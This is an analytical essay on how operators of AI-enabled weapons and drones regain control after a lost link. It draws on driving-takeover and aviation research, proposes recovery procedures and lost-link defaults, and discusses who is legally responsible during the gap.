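In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave some drivers five seconds' warning of an obstacle and others seven. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally took over less well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off.

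Understanding a scene also takes time. In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately after longer videos, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. An operator who looks at a valley for ten seconds may therefore know where the vehicles are before she knows where they are going.

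Drivers who understand their surroundings better don't always take over better from an automated car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes mixed results, including several studies that found no such benefit. Mental load and spare capacity seemed to matter more. The results differ partly because researchers don't always distinguish a reflex, such as grabbing the wheel, from a takeover. An army would make the same mistake if it measured takeovers by how quickly an operator touches the controls.

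Extra warning generally helps, but perhaps only up to a point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* proposes an inverted U, in which outcomes, including safety and how drivers feel about the takeover, are poor when drivers get much less time than they need, improve with more time, and eventually get worse again. The curve is a proposal for further research, so it does not justify giving an operator less time.

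#### What transfers to soldiers

Pilots resemble military operators more than drivers do, and they have similar trouble with surprise. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots on emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it did in training, but more slowly and with more variation when it came unexpectedly.

In military tasks, as in driving, people probably act before they understand the situation, differ widely, and do better after practice and with an alarm they can hear or feel. Driving times don't transfer, though, and are better treated as a minimum for the brigade's operator than as an estimate. A driver looks through a windscreen at one road and mostly needs to avoid hitting anything. The operator looks at a delayed picture from one of six aircraft and has to decide whether the people in it are soldiers, while an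 enemy tries to mislead her.

Even the experiments on cars leave out drivers who take over without an alarm. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many drivers intervene on their own initiative, so there is no alarm from which to measure their response. Soldiers will often have to intervene without an alarm too, because software that misidentifies a vehicle usually doesn't warn of its own mistake.

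No public experiment appears to have studied soldiers losing control of an AI-enabled weapon during an attack and trying to regain it. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* noted that almost every system has its own shutdown procedure, but that there had been little technical work on general methods for handing over control safely. The closest military evidence covers smaller parts of the problem, such as how people catch up after an interruption.

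### Recovering control step by step

The following sequence combines steps from these fields, and no one has tested it as a whole with weapon crews. Suppose again that the brigade's operator loses the link to an armed aircraft at 14:05 and regains it at 14:11.

To regain control, the operator first has to notice that she has lost it. The console can detect a dead link, but not that she has misunderstood the situation. A wrong prediction is a useful warning sign. If she expected the aircraft to turn west and it turned east, she should treat that as a loss of control until she knows why. The crew can check who has authority by asking aloud who has the aircraft. If nobody claims it, or two people do, they have lost control of it even if every screen is working.

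The next step is to put the aircraft in the safest state available before anyone investigates the cause, even though the cause may be trivial, because the aircraft keeps moving while they investigate. At 14:05 it should automatically suspend its permission to attack and start circling. If the link works but the crew has lost understanding or authority, any crew member should be able to order the aircraft to do this.

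Then she has to work out what happened. A list of the important changes may help her more than a video replay. In 2005 Mark St. John and colleagues interrupted people who were monitoring simulated airspace, then gave them different tools for catching up. Such a list helped them recover, but an instant replay did not. The operator's list might show that the aircraft flew two circuits, that a patrol entered the farmhouse at 14:08 and that the target vehicle moved 300 metres. It should also include any change in the orders or the software's settings.

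Somebody must now take authority explicitly. In crewed aircraft, one pilot says "you have control", the other replies "I have control", and the first confirms it. The operator and her colleague can do the same, and their aircraft should accept commands from only one of them at a time. The person asked to take over must also be free to answer "not yet", because otherwise the exchange can give authority to someone who isn't able to use it.

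The person in charge can then decide whether to resume or abort the attack, and this has to be a new decision. The approval given at 14:03 was for a vehicle in a different place with no patrol nearby, so the aircraft should have cancelled it when the link failed. If the software reinstates that approval at 14:11, restoring the link could trigger the attack that the failure had interrupted.

Finally, the crew records the event, with separate times for the link and for control. If the operator understood the situation again and had taken back authority by 14:14, the link was down for six minutes but she was without control for nine. An army that logs only the six minutes will underestimate how long control was lost, and may spend its whole budget for fixing the problem on better radios.

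#### Twenty seconds left, twenty-seven needed

The difference matters most just before an attack. In this illustrative case, the link returns 20 seconds before a munition would hit its target. A trained operator needs the following time:

| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 |
| Understand the situation and the munition's state | 12 |
| Decide | 8 |
| Send the command and have it take effect | 4 |
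| Total | 27 |

The operator has seven seconds too few to make an informed choice. If the munition attacks unless she stops it, it will hit the target before she can make one, even though the log will show a working link and an operator at her console. If it holds its attack unless she tells it to continue, she loses only time. If it can circle and come back three minutes later, she has 200 seconds from the moment the link returned, which is ample.

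She could also press "abort" without understanding the situation, which would take about seven seconds. That would stop the attack, and would be right if the munition hadn't already stopped it. But if aborting is correct whatever the facts are, a person isn't needed to do it. The machine can hold by default more reliably than a person, who might freeze.

The 27 seconds may also be an average. If one operator in twenty needs more than 45, the software should hold whenever less than 45 seconds remain. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link briefly before every attack, and the brigade would lose some targets. A ship's gun can't hold for 27 seconds against a missile that will hit in 20. A commander who allows it to fire then is relying on a decision made beforehand, since nobody can regain control in time.

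### Losing control of an intelligence network

A single aircraft can circle while its operator catches up, but in a network of many people and programs, a mistake may spread before anyone finds it.

In an invented example, a headquarters uses software to combine phone intercepts, patrol reports and pictures from an allied drone. At 09:00 the link to the drone fails. The software keeps its map complete by continuing to show a suspected rocket truck at its last known position, a farm, but doesn't mark the position as old.

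| Person | How control is lost | How that person could regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor manager | Reports the dead link to the technicians but not to the analysts | Flag everything that depends on the drone |
| Analyst | Takes the old position for a new sighting and reports it | Open the original picture and check its time |
| Targeting officer | Ends her shift at 09:30, expecting her replacement to confirm the report, while he assumes that she already has | Hand over a list of open questions, item by item |
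| Commander | Approves an attack on the farm at 09:35 from a summary that doesn't mention the gap | Ask when somebody last saw the truck |
| Operator | Receives a target that four people have already handled | Look through the aircraft's camera, refuse and explain why |

The sensor manager understands the fault better than anyone but loses the ability to affect what others do with the data. The analyst and the commander lose understanding. The two targeting officers lose track of who has authority over the report. Each of them could have stopped the mistake by asking one question, but nothing on their screens showed a reason to ask.

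At 09:40 the link returns, and new pictures show that the truck has left. The software moves the symbol on the map but doesn't correct the analyst's report, the target file or the commander's approval, so the attack on the farm is still going ahead. Only the operator is left to stop it, and she can if she sees a family unloading a tractor. But if the weapon flies to a set of coordinates without a camera, she has no better information than the commander.

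To regain control, the headquarters has to withdraw every decision that relied on the old position, which depends on good records. Suppose the report went into three summaries, and officers used each summary in four different target files. One officer can reopen and check those 12 files in two hours, at ten minutes each. If nobody recorded which files used the report, the headquarters has to suspend and check all 200 of its files, which would take one officer more than 33 hours. A commander under pressure would probably refuse to stop for that long.

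The sensor manager knew about the fault 35 minutes before the commander approved the attack. She is probably too junior to cancel an attack, but the headquarters could let her suspend any attack that depends on a failed sensor, and require the commander to give a reason for lifting the suspension. She would sometimes delay a valid attack, but a delay is easier to correct than a strike on a farm, unless the target is about to fire.

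### Who answers for what happens in the gap?

It isn't fair to hold an operator responsible for something that happened while she had no link to the system. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that when a system gives people too little time and situation awareness to intervene, the human "never was in control". Responsibility then lies with whoever designed, bought or released the system in that condition.

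Courts and investigators don't always see it that way. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it, too late for any driver to take over. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the woman behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road. They also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and for failing to guard against the inattention that comes with monitoring a machine.

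In a military case, the law is clearer about the state's responsibility than about any individual's. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, including launching a weapon. For individuals, criminal law generally requires proof that the person intended or knew what would happen. Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, and a machine can't commit a crime.

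The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*, because nobody can predict their behaviour well enough to answer for it. This worry is often exaggerated when applied to lost links. A link failure is foreseeable, and people choose what the weapon will do when it happens. A commander who releases a weapon that keeps attacking without a link can answer for that choice. If the weapon was supposed to fly home and a software fault sent it towards a city, as with the Fire Scout, investigators should look at the engineers, the testers and whoever accepted the software.

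Some accidents will still happen even when everyone takes reasonable care. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" for such cases, under which a state would compensate victims of autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove a crime. This would help the victims, but a rich army might treat the payments as a routine expense.

A unit can reduce later arguments by writing down, before the mission starts, who answers for each phase. The commander who approved the lost-link default would answer for harm that follows from it, even after the link returns, until an operator understands the situation again and has said "I have control". In the munition example, the operator shouldn't answer for an impact 20 seconds after the link returned, because she needed 27 seconds to make her own decision.
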